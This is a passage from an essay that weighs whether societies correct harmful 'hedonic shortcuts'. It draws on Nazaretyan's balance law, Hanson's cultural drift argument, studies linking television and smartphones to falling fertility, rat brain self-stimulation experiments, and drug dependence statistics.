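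The law concerns catastrophes that societies bring on themselves, not pleasure. Nazaretyan drew it from anthropology, history and historical psychology, then used figures on violence to test one implication, that the share of people who die violently should not rise as weapons improve. He divides the number of deliberate killings in a century by the sum of the populations at the century's start, middle and end. He puts deaths from all the wars of the 20th century at 100 to 120 million, or about 1 per cent of the summed population of 10.1 billion. The share was about the same in the 19th century, although he estimates that weapons became a million times more powerful in the hundred years up to the middle of the 20th. He finds that violent death declined unevenly over thousands of years, and infers that cultural restraint must have grown to offset the weapons.

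His case for a long decline depends heavily on killings outside war in early societies. He has only indirect evidence for these killings, and scholars still dispute how violent those societies were. The decline could also have causes other than restraint. Medicine saves some of the wounded, for example, and a large country can fight a war with a smaller share of its people.

The formula is imprecise because Nazaretyan left both functions unspecified and wrote that they were still "under consideration". Suppose technological power doubles and f₁(R) is *R*. If f₂(T) is *T*, regulation must also double to keep the society equally stable. If f₂(T) is the square root of *T*, regulation must improve by only about 41 per cent, and if it is the square of *T*, regulation must quadruple. The formula therefore gives the direction in which regulation must move but not the rate, which is what Graham's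 condition is about.

Regulation and technology may not be independent either. Nazaretyan thinks a new source of power produces euphoria, which simplifies people's thinking, so regulation gets worse when a society needs more of it. Some technologies might even change the people who would have to correct the problem.

Nazaretyan's historical cases suggest that correction can be very slow. Iron weapons appeared in the 12th and 11th centuries BC. They were cheaper and lighter than bronze ones, so rulers could arm the whole male population instead of a small professional army, and these rulers boasted in stone inscriptions of how many enemies they had killed. Nazaretyan places the response about 500 years or more later, in the moral teaching of the age of Socrates, the Buddha and Confucius, when commanders began to value reaching their aims over the number of dead. He also thinks that a society's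 ability to change depended on marginal groups whom others had neglected and despised. If so, the people in Graham's account who seem eccentric to their neighbours may be useful to everyone else.

Another of his cases hardly counts as a correction. Stone Age hunters with improved weapons killed far more animals than they could eat, and up to 90 per cent of big animals disappeared. The human population of the middle latitudes then fell sharply. Farming eventually fed many more people than hunting had, which made the lost animals less necessary but did not bring them back.

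### From weapons to pleasures

Turchin and Denkenberger extend the law to new ways of getting pleasure. They think a society adapts by either banning a product or making a lighter form of it part of social life. They say vodka could almost wipe out northern native peoples, whereas France has a long tradition of drinking wine. But they doubt that societies can maintain this balance if technology advances very fast.

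Evidence about weapons may not apply to pleasures. Weapons harm people who would rather avoid them, so victims and their relatives have strong reasons to demand restraint, but people seek out the hedonic shortcuts that harm them. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge this difference when they compare wireheading with other global catastrophes. They note that people would generally not mind succumbing to wireheading and might even promote it.

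Another difference is that failing to restrain weapons may destroy a society, while a society that fails to restrain a hedonic shortcut may last for centuries with its members worse off by their own considered values. Its survival is therefore poor evidence that it has corrected the problem.

It is also hard to tell whether a society has learned to limit a product's harm or has merely got used to it. Wine at dinner may replace heavier drinking or add to it, and it would look like a settled custom either way. Turchin and Denkenberger say that alcoholism in Russia is declining as people find better alternatives, such as social networks and games. If those alternatives are also harmful shortcuts, people are only replacing one problem with others.

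### Judging by the survivors

Nazaretyan's law risks being true by definition. If good regulation means whatever kept a society alive, then every society that survived had enough of it and every one that failed had too little, so no evidence could count against the law. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure regulation before they knew the outcome. Nazaretyan proposes three components that might make this possible: the complexity of a society's organisation, of the information in its culture, and of the average person's thinking. But he was still working on how to measure them, and some of his examples look like hindsight. He calls Confucian China a textbook case of regulation far ahead of technology without giving a score for either. The figures on violence partly answer the objection, since a society can survive with a high or low rate of killing.

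The argument also suffers from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only by the cases that lasted. Nazaretyan opens his article with a passage by the writer G. S. Pomerants, who says that humanity's moral tasks kept getting harder but people must have fulfilled them, because otherwise everything would have fallen to pieces long ago. Anyone able to make this argument lives in a society that survived, so they could make it even if few societies had survived.

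Suppose ten separate societies face the same crisis, and each has a one in five chance of surviving it. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The descendants of a surviving society could find that it had overcome every crisis in its history, even though most societies in the same position had failed.

Nazaretyan writes that constructive solutions were less frequent than collapses, and in his shorter account he calls the law a "selective mechanism" that discarded unbalanced societies. This supports a weaker claim than that societies correct themselves. It describes selection between groups, in which humanity carries on because there were many societies and some of them got through. Having many separate societies gives some protection against failure. If the whole world formed a single society with the same odds, its chance of getting through would be one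 in five, not 89 per cent.

Clear cases of societies ruined by a pleasure are hard to find. Turchin and Denkenberger point to the native populations of Siberia and America, which declined after alcohol arrived. But disease and conquest came at about the same time, so it is unclear how much of the decline alcohol caused. The nearest parallel in Nazaretyan's work is a mountain tribe in Indochina that obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. He reports that the hunters wiped out the local animals and then shot one another, and that the survivors left the mountains.

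In both cases, outsiders brought a finished product to people who had no customs for dealing with it. Nazaretyan thinks such leaps are unusual, because most societies develop their technologies gradually. If new products came quickly enough, though, every society would be in a position like the tribe's.

### Whether the ability to adapt limits adoption

Robin Hanson argues in *Assimilated Futures*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that it is backwards to fear technology will change faster than society can adapt, because a society's ability to adapt is one of the main limits on how fast it adopts new technology. If he is right, the arrival rate and the correction time in Little's law are linked. A society that adjusts slowly would also adopt new products slowly, which would keep its backlog down.

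Hanson quotes the writer Venkatesh Rao, who argued in 2012 that successful products barely change what users experience. An airline passenger travels at 500 miles an hour but feels only what an ancestor could have felt on a fast chariot or a boat. Rao thinks designers work to create this sense of normality and that products that break it tend to fail.

Rao also gives an exception, which Overcoming Bias includes. Abundant food arrived before people knew whether they could cope with it, and widespread obesity suggests that most could not. The same can happen with other hedonic shortcuts, because people adopt a product when it is easy to start using, while the need for correction depends on its effects years later. A strange or confusing device may fail for lack of users, but a limit on unfamiliar experiences does little to keep out hedonic shortcuts such as candy bars, which appeal immediately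 to instincts people already have.

Commenters on Overcoming Bias raised other objections. One wrote that the limit might hold back 99 technologies out of 100, but the one that got through could still cause a lot of change. A minority could also adopt a technology for short-term gain and leave other people with the harms. Another commenter asked whose permission a change needs. Container shipping and interstate highways allowed American factories to leave the big old cities, though no one had made the change acceptable to the workers who lived there. An addictive product needs its users' consent only on the day they start, when they know least about how they will feel later.

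Hanson's argument works better for products with an obvious danger. Most people never try heroin because they have heard what it does, and their caution limits its spread even where it is easy to buy. But people can be warned about a harm only after someone has suffered it. A new product that seems harmless can spread for years before its users have reason to be cautious, and by then many may find it hard to stop.

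## Whether selection between cultures does the correcting

A harm can also shrink without anybody noticing it. If a habit leaves a group with fewer children or fewer recruits, groups that avoid the habit will make up more of the next generation. This is not correction in the sense used so far, because nobody connects the habit with the damage or changes a law.

Miller expects some lineages to escape the Great Temptation this way. Personality is partly heritable, so some families should resist better than others. He predicts that descendants of the more resistant families will evolve more self-control and a horror of virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception. In 2006 he thought this was already happening among Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists. He gave no birth rates for these groups, and the activists are an odd inclusion because opposing consumerism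 doesn't by itself lead people to have more children.

Customs can spread faster than genes, partly because people pick them up from others besides their parents, and that affects which customs selection favours.

### Why people copy harmful habits

In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, the cultural evolution theorists Boyd and Richerson trace harmful customs to people's ability to learn by copying others, which also made humans successful. Their main example of its benefits is the kayak. Arctic hunters built kayaks that sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms but could cross rough, freezing seas. A stranger left on an arctic beach with driftwood and seal skins would almost certainly fail to make one. A young hunter succeeds because he copies his father and cousins, perhaps trying one or two changes of his own. Over many generations, small improvements accumulate into a design that nobody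 could have invented alone.

Boyd and Richerson conclude that copying saves effort only if people accept most of what they see without checking it, and that people who do this will also take up some harmful beliefs. Evolution could not have given people a mind that accepts every good custom and rejects every bad one, because such a mind would have to do the checking that copying avoids. Boyd and Richerson compare this to the sense of taste, in which bitterness is an easy but rough warning of poison. Many poisons aren't bitter, and some bitter foods are safe once cooked.

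Superstimuli make instincts misfire, as when a bird sits on a giant egg, and many evolutionary psychologists explain harmful modern behaviour in the same way. Copying is a second source of error, because it can spread a harmful habit even if the habit appeals to no instinct.

Mistakes should last longest where people can't easily try the alternatives or see the results. A hunter can compare two kayaks, but nobody can try life with one child and life with four before choosing. Boyd and Richerson give the balance between work and family as an example of a choice that people find hard to judge, and they think people mostly follow custom in such choices.

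A custom that passes only from parents to children will die out if it stops people having children, but one that also passes through friends, teachers or television can spread even if its followers have fewer children, provided other people's children adopt it quickly enough. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, failed to recruit enough converts to sustain their numbers. Selection between cultures therefore favours customs that gain the most followers from births and conversions combined, and these could include hedonic shortcuts.

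### Hanson's four quantities

Hanson thinks selection kept cultures on course until about three hundred years ago and has since largely stopped doing so. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that a culture stays adaptive only if there is enough variety among cultures, and enough selection between them, to keep up with changes in the environment and with changes in norms that have nothing to do with survival. He gives no formula, but a rough version would be:

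variety × selection > environmental change + internal change

The two terms on the left multiply because selection has nothing to work on unless cultures differ. If variety and selection each fell to a tenth of their former level, the correction they provide would fall to a hundredth. Hanson believes that all four quantities have moved the wrong way:

| Quantity | Three hundred years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
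| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | One dominant culture shared by the world's elites |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and epidemics | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Environmental change | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Internal change | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who push for new norms |

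He exempts technology and business, where people can still experiment and drop what fails. He worries about norms that people can't easily depart from on their own. He considers falling fertility the most plausible sign of trouble, and also lists drug addiction, mental illness, and excessive spending on education and medicine.

Some of this drift may be random, but Hanson also expects people to slide back toward inclinations that farming societies had trained out of them, such as laziness and living for the present. On this view, shortcuts succeed partly because old restraints have lapsed, not only because the products have become stronger. A "maladaptive" change is not necessarily a bad one, since his list of likely results includes less self-control and lower fertility, but also less war and more democracy.

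Hanson measures hardly any of this, and selection may be stronger than he suggests. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) reports that, at 2023 rates, women would have 0.72 children each in South Korea and 2.85 in Israel. A gap that size would multiply Israeli culture about fourfold relative to South Korean culture in every generation if children always kept their parents' culture, but that assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

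Hanson sees no attractive remedy. Breaking the world into many insular groups would restore variety but slow innovation. Reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection, at what he calls "obviously severe costs". Human-level AI could add selection, but only if AI systems were free to evolve cultures separate from human ones. In *Our Big Oops*, he also considers replacing natural selection with some other process for guiding culture, which he thinks would be even more radical.

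*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a writer who interviewed Hanson, describes another of his proposals, which is to let foundations reinvest all their income. He says a British court ruling prevented this in the 1800s. He expects that their wealth would grow until interest rates fell to the economy's growth rate. Investors would then have reason to care about the distant future, and he would let them take over more of what custom now governs. According to the interviewer, the change Hanson prefers is a "quite extreme" reform of global governance.

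The interviewer also considers milder remedies and finds an obstacle to each. A government could subsidise unusual communities, but their children would join the mainstream unless the communities were very insular, and most voters would call an insular community a cult. It could instead try to make its national culture more adaptive, but most attempts at cultural engineering have failed, and the history of Social Darwinism has made the idea taboo.

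### How fast a strict group can grow

Hanson thinks birth rates are the main pressure left, so his argument depends on who is having children. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo put world fertility at 2.20 children per woman in 2023, just above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population steady. Among the 38 mostly rich countries in the OECD, the median fell from 1.71 in 2007 to 1.44 in 2023, and 37 of the 38 were below 2.1.

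Hanson contrasts these countries with the Amish, a traditionalist Christian group in North America, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. He writes that both groups have been doubling every twenty years and would dominate the world in a few centuries. He compares them to the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by growing at that pace for three centuries. He gives no source for the rate.

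Whether such growth can continue depends on how many children stay in the group. If women have *n* children each and a share *r* of them remain, the group multiplies in each generation by roughly:

growth = (n ÷ 2) × r

Suppose women in a strict group have six children each, generations are 25 years apart, the group starts as one in every 10,000 people, and the rest of the world's population stays constant. These figures are invented.

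| Share of children who stay | Growth per generation | Years to double | Years to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 times | 17 | 232 |
| 70% | 2.1 times | 23 | 310 |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 43 | 568 |
| 33% | none | never | never |

To double every twenty years, this group would have to keep about 79 per cent of its children as members. If it kept only a third, it would not grow, even with families four times the size of the OECD median. Those who left would also add to the mainstream population, so high fertility in strict groups can help a low-fertility culture survive.

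For selection between cultures to do the correcting, a group would have to keep its children in the culture for centuries while growing thousands of times larger and losing much of its isolation. A commenter on the forum post *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* expects the Amish and Mennonites to change as they grow, with liberal branches splitting off and becoming the new majority. By some counts, which Hanson's interviewer mentions, a tenth of Americans descend from the Puritans of the *Mayflower*, but hardly any of them live as Puritans.

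Selection could also raise fertility inside the mainstream, if people from large families go on to have large families themselves. The gain in average family size per generation would be:

gain = b × (variance ÷ mean)

*b* is how much of a parent's difference from the average family size passes to each child, through genes or upbringing. The formula includes the variance because large families supply more than their share of the next generation. With a mean of 1.5 children and a variance of 1.5, the average child grows up in a family of 2.5. If *b* were 0.1, family size would rise by 0.1 children per generation and take about 165 years to get from 1.44 to 2.1. If *b* were 0.3, it would take about 55 years. Both values of *b* are made up, and the calculation assumes that nothing else pushes fertility down. The OECD median fell by 0.27 in 16 years, which is more than selection would add in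 two generations if *b* were 0.1.

### Soap operas and family size

Television could reduce births by entertaining people who would otherwise be raising children, or by showing viewers a different kind of family to copy. Evidence from Brazil favours the second explanation.

Brazil's fertility fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no population control policy, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Meanwhile, television spread from 8 per cent of households in 1970 to 81 per cent in 1991, and most Brazilians came to watch the soap operas of one network, Rede Globo. In 115 of these soaps, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one.

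*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) estimates the effect of Globo's signal by comparing areas that received it in different years. Where the signal was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 0.6 percentage points lower, or 6 per cent of the average. Two more years of schooling had a similar effect. Births fell only after the signal arrived. The effect was 8 per cent among women aged 25 to 34 and 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44, but not significant among younger women. This suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

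Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name their children after soap characters, and the fall in births was larger among women close in age to the heroines. A rival network that relied on imported shows had no significant effect. If television reduced births mainly by keeping couples entertained, the rival network should have reduced them too, unless too few people watched it.

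These results fit Boyd and Richerson's account better than Miller's. Brazilian women seem to have copied a new idea of how many children to have, rather than swapped children for the pleasure of watching television. This was a loss in fitness but may well have been a gain by the women's considered values, which the census did not record. The effect was modest compared with the overall fall in Brazil's fertility, which more than halved between 1970 and 1990.

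### Smartphones and the fall since 2007

Smartphones are a more obvious hedonic shortcut than soap operas, and several economists suspect that smartphones have reduced births. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo compared 128 countries in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (2026) and found that teenage births typically began to fall faster when smartphones arrived. Between 2003 and 2019, the time American teenagers spent socialising in person fell from 68 minutes a day to 38, while their leisure time on computers rose from 22 minutes to 96.

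Their model describes how this could happen to a whole group of friends at once. Each teenager compares two ways of spending an afternoon:

value of meeting in person = α(1 − m) + θ

value of being on the phone = β + δm − p

The share of friends who are on their phones is *m*, the price of a phone is *p*, and θ is how much a teenager likes company. A phone is worth β even to someone whose friends don't have one, while α and δ measure how much meeting up and being on the phone each gain from having friends there. When *p* falls, a few more teenagers switch to phones, which makes meeting up less worthwhile for the rest. If α + δ is large compared with the differences in taste, the group can tip from mostly meeting up to mostly being on their phones, and a small rise in price won't reverse the change. A collective trap could form this way, although the equations don't show whether teenagers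 would prefer to go back.

In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate broadband's effect on teenage birth rates in American counties, using the fact that rugged terrain makes networks harder to build. They report that ten extra percentage points of broadband in a county caused an 18.9-point larger fall in the rate between 2003 and 2018. This is suspiciously large, since 60 extra points would then cause an extra fall of more than 100 per cent. Rugged counties probably differ from flat ones in other ways that affect births.

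From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) compared 914 counties where the network covered over 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it covered under 10 per cent. They estimated that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8.0 per cent among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent among those aged 20 to 24. Together with smaller effects at older ages, these reductions would account for 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in America's general fertility rate between 2007 and 2011. The coverage of two rival carriers, which didn't sell the iPhone, had no such effect on births among young women in 2008 and 2009.

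The paper has not been peer reviewed, and iPhones were still rare. *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026), an economist's blog post, quotes Tyler Cowen's calculation that only 5.5 per cent of American adults had an iPhone in 2010. Myers and Hooper use higher figures for people in their early twenties in May 2011, and estimate that at least one partner had an iPhone in about 27 per cent of possible couples in covered areas. Births in those couples would have to be 14 to 37 per cent lower to explain the results. Most children born in 2011 were conceived before then, when fewer people had iPhones, so the drop would have to be even larger. Myers and Hooper reply that iPhones can affect people who don't own one, if their friends stop holding parties.

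The blog post also objects that covered counties were much more urban, and that births were already falling faster in urban areas. Myers and Hooper reweighted the other counties to make them comparable, but one of their two methods relied so heavily on a few counties that the 1,399 provided only as much information as 77 equally weighted ones. That method also found a drop in births among women aged 20 to 24 when they tested it with a false iPhone arrival date of 2006, a year before the actual release. Their other method, which matches counties on past birth trends, passed this test and gave the larger estimates. Neither method found an effect among Black women, which is hard to explain if smartphones affect everyone's social life.

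Other researchers doubt that the phone mattered so much. In McPhillips's *Smartphones arrived just before the US fertility rate plunged*, the sociologist Sarah Hayford points out that long-acting contraception became much more available to young Americans in the same years. The epidemiologist Alison Gemmill adds that those years came before most of the endless scrolling and personalised content that people now associate with phones. If early iPhones did reduce births, addictive apps are unlikely to be the main reason.

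The fall was also steepest in unintended births. A teenager who avoids an unwanted pregnancy because she stayed at home with her phone has fewer descendants, but she may be glad of it. Adults who want children but don't have them are better evidence that a culture is failing by its members' considered values. *How smartphone use is linked to falling birth rates* (Kunert, 2026) reports that German women want 1.76 children on average but have 1.35, and that the gap has recently doubled. The sociologist Martin Bujard blames much of the recent trouble in Germany on rising housing costs and inflation, which are not hedonic shortcuts.

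*Wide and Shallow* makes the broadest case that technology is keeping adults from having families. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue that cheap, shallow contact online takes time away from the deeper relationships that lead to marriage and children. In their model, keeping phones at their 2007 price would have prevented 43 per cent of the American decline. This figure comes from a simulation fitted to the data, so it shows how large the effect could be if the model is right. They attribute 70 per cent of the fall in children per American adult to fewer people being married. In Finland, by contrast, about three-quarters of the recent fall in first births happened among people who already had partners, which is harder to blame on phones keeping people apart.

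### What selection leaves uncorrected

Selection acts only on harms that leave a group with fewer children or members. Smoking reduces the number of descendants only slightly, so a population of smokers could persist for a very long time. A practice that makes people miserable can even spread if those people have large families or recruit well.

Selection between cultures is also slow compared with the arrival of new products. If selection took 300 years to remove a shortcut and a new one arrived every five years, an average of 60 would be awaiting removal at any time, by Little's law. Many of those products would disappear or change long before selection removed them, so a group that had adapted to one might have no defence against its replacement.

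People can correct some errors faster by reasoning about them than by waiting for selection between cultures. Boyd and Richerson write that human innovations are "not completely blind" and would be less blind if people understood cultural evolution better. Researchers can discover that a product causes disease while its users are still alive, and the users can stop without anyone having to replace them. Reasoning works less well on norms such as family size, where the results take decades to appear and people disagree about which results they want.

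Hanson expects this ability to weaken too, because he thinks innovation will stop once the population shrinks. Boyd disagrees. In an interview that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he says that science now depends more on specialised institutions than on the number of people, and that he would worry if only 100,000 people were left. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, wrote that his results were "not a forecast".

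Even if selection worked quickly, people might not want the result. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should, and the losses Hanson fears, such as liberal values and technology, matter mainly to people who already belong to the liberal culture. Hanson replies in the comments that this is his point, because Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop a Christian one from replacing it. *Our Big Oops* adds that anyone who hopes to achieve something through their descendants needs to have children.

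That is a good reason to care about survival, but it makes selection a poor remedy for the people who have the problem. A couple who would have liked a second child aren't helped when someone else's family grows. Hanson also predicts that once the Amish or the Haredim dominated the world, they would build a rich, peaceful monoculture of their own, and it would start to drift too.

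## Experiments and surveys on direct pleasure

The more strongly a hedonic shortcut attracts people, the more selection or reform has to correct. Researchers have tested this attraction most directly by letting animals electrically stimulate their own brains. Philosophers have asked people whether they would swap their lives for a perfect illusion. In the best-known results, rats keep stimulating themselves until they starve, while people turn down the illusion. Both results depend heavily on the available alternatives.

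### A lever and a wire

Late in 1953, James Olds sent a half-second pulse of current into a rat's brain whenever the rat entered one corner of its enclosure. Olds recalls in a later article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, that the rat stayed in that corner after the third pulse. Nobody definitively verified where the tip of that electrode was, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. Some of the next animals seemed to dislike the current, so Olds and Peter Milner had to map the brain site by site.

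For this they used a small box with a large lever that switched on the current, and published the results in Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. Each rat had three hours with the current on, then 30 minutes with it off, and the researchers counted the 30-second intervals in which it pressed at least once. More pressing with the current on meant that the stimulated brain site was rewarding. Rats avoided stimulation at some sites and ignored it at others. In the septal area, near the front of the brain, the reward's control over the rats' behaviour was extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used".

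In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats pressed a lever that did nothing about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the lever sent current to an electrode toward the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, they often pressed it about 5,000 times an hour and kept this up for months of daily sessions. Sceptics suggested that the current merely agitated an animal in a cramped box. Olds answered with a maze experiment, in which rats ran faster from one day to the next even on the first run of the morning, before they had received any current. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, accepting more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal. Olds estimated in 1958 that the drive was in some cases "at least twice as strong" as hunger,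 while his later article says that rats took four times as much shock.

Whether a rat became sated depended on where its electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, and still only about 1,000 times when it had all 24 hours.

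The most famous result is that rats will starve for electrical brain stimulation. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) tested hungry rats that could press for either food or stimulation. Some chose stimulation even though they needed the food to live. In a later article, Olds describes a similar experiment in which rats could get food for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough for a healthy meal. When the experimenters offered stimulation during that time, the rats gave up food almost entirely and would have died without intervention.

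The short mealtime matters because a rat that spent it on the other lever had no chance to eat later. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let one rat press whenever it liked for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping. But it must have taken breaks to drink, because no rat survives 20 days without water. Even with such a strong drive to press, the rat still met its basic needs when they could wait a few minutes.

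*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to refute the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. Rats received continuous stimulation of a major reward pathway for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. This shows that the current does not destroy appetite, but the experiment didn't test whether rats would choose stimulation over food, since the experimenters delivered the current and the animals gave up nothing to get it.

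### Electrodes in people

The human evidence comes from a small number of seriously ill patients. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains at Tulane University. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he describes a man with epilepsy who had buttons that each stimulated a different site in his brain. The button the man pressed most often made him irritable, because he felt he was about to recover a memory but never could. He found another button more pleasant but pressed it less, which fits the distinction between wanting and liking.

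Moan and Heath reported a more dramatic case in 1972, in *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male*. A young man pressed his stimulation button as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers disconnected him. That peak of about 500 presses an hour was a tenth of the rate Olds often saw in rats with electrodes toward the back of the hypothalamus. The researchers were trying to change the man's sexual orientation, a grossly unethical aim that also gave them a reason to look for strong effects.

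The clearest case of compulsion is the woman with a pain implant whom Turchin and Denkenberger describe. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports that she was 48 and had the electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. According to their account, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she ran the device continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum strength and added short bursts at full strength. The bursts aroused her but never brought her to orgasm. Scans showed that stimulation raised energy use on both sides of her brain. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

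Other patients did better. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a report from the University of Michigan, mentions "extreme euphoria" from stimulating some brain sites, and pain relief and a feeling of well-being from others. Olds writes that patients who stimulated themselves were happier and deteriorated less than patients on drugs, though he admits the reports were often confused. He thought the method would never spread beyond medicine, because electrodes leave scars in the brain that can cause epilepsy. The studies had few patients and no comparison groups, so they can't show what share of healthy people would behave like Portenoy's patient.

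### When there is something else to do

Drugs are the closest thing to a brain electrode that people use in large numbers, and drug experiments on animals once looked equally grim. In *Toxicity Associated with Long-Term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-Administration in the Rat*, Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to cocaine or heroin for 30 days. Nine in ten rats on cocaine died, and about a third of those on heroin. But a rat in a bare cage has little to do except take the drug.

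The psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues suspected that this was why rats took so much, so they built Rat Park, a large enclosure where males and females lived together. In *Effect of Early and Later Colony Housing on Oral Ingestion of Morphine in Rats* (1981), they raised rats either alone in cages or in the colony. When the rats were 65 days old, half of each group swapped places. The researchers then offered all of them water and a series of sweet drinks, some of which contained morphine. Rats living in the colony at the time drank less of the morphine than isolated rats did, but no less of the drinks without it. A rat's current housing mattered much more than where it had grown up. The researchers suggested that colony rats avoided morphine because it interfered with their complex social life.

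Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Petrie (1996), in *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption in Wistar Rats*, found no such effect of housing and suspected that genetic differences between stocks of rats explained the original result. Bozarth, Murray and Wise had reported in 1989 that isolation could affect how much heroin rats injected, but that rats living in groups also injected heroin and cocaine. By contrast, Solinas and colleagues found in *Reversal of Cocaine Addiction by Environmental Enrichment* (2008) that moving mice to a more interesting cage reduced behaviour resembling addiction. Rat Park is therefore weak evidence by itself. It also compares whole ways of life, so it can't show which part of colony life made the difference.

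In a later experiment, reported in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) had rats choose between a lever that delivered an injection of cocaine and one that delivered water sweetened with saccharin. The rats could not have both, and 94 per cent preferred the saccharin. Higher doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and most rats that had already escalated their cocaine use also switched to saccharin.

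The rats that chose saccharin over cocaine gave up one hedonic shortcut for another, since saccharin has no calories, so their choice doesn't show that natural rewards beat artificial ones. The preference also depends on timing, as rats that choose again while cocaine is still acting on them tend to choose more cocaine. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of this research, describes a similar "priming effect" in brain stimulation, in which a recent burst makes a rat work harder for the next.

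Venniro and colleagues tested social contact, an alternative closer to what people fear losing. In *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models* (2018), rats that had learned to inject methamphetamine or heroin could instead press a lever that opened a door to another rat. They nearly always chose the other rat. This held for both sexes, for different doses and even for rats that scored high on a test of addiction. The preference weakened when the researchers made the rats wait for company or paired it with a shock. As in the ten-hour example, the choice depended on how hard the real good was to get as well as how appealing the substitute was.

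### How many users become dependent

People outside laboratories usually have alternatives, and most who try a drug never become dependent on it. *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) used a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to calculate the share of users who had ever been dependent. *Probability and Predictors of Transition from First Use to Dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) used a larger survey to estimate the share who would eventually become dependent.

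| Drug | Users ever dependent (Anthony and colleagues) | Users expected to become dependent (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The tobacco figures differ largely because the later survey asked smokers about dependence only if they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, which leaves out people who tried a few and stopped. Tobacco still comes first in both columns, although a cigarette gives a much milder pleasure than heroin or cocaine. Smokers can repeat the dose twenty times a day, in company, for little money, and in most places legally. The intensity of a single experience is a poor guide to how many people will become dependent on a product. People worried about hedonic shortcuts should perhaps worry less about a future device that produces intense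 pleasure than about mild pleasures that are easy to repeat during an ordinary day.

These rates describe people who chose to try a drug in the conditions of their time. If a drug became cheaper or more respectable, different people would try it and existing users might take more. The Vietnam War was close to a test of such a change, because it put young Americans where strong heroin was cheap and easy to find.

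The sociologist Lee Robins followed Army enlisted men who left Vietnam in September 1971. Her team interviewed about 900 of them within a year of their return, including many who had tested positive for drugs on departure, and later did a second round of interviews. About a fifth of the soldiers had been addicted to narcotics in Vietnam. In *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993), Robins reports that only 5 per cent of those men were addicted again in their first year at home, and 12 per cent at any time in the first three years. About half of the formerly addicted men used heroin again after they came home, but most of those did not become addicted again.

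So heroin addiction is not always permanent, though people at the time believed it was. The study can't show which change ended the men's addiction, because nearly everything changed at once. They left behind the danger and boredom of the war, their friends from the unit, and a cheap supply of heroin that was pure enough to smoke. At home, heroin was expensive and weak, and most users injected it. The soldiers could also leave a place where heroin use was common, but few societies can move their members away from a shortcut that the whole country has adopted.

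### The experience machine

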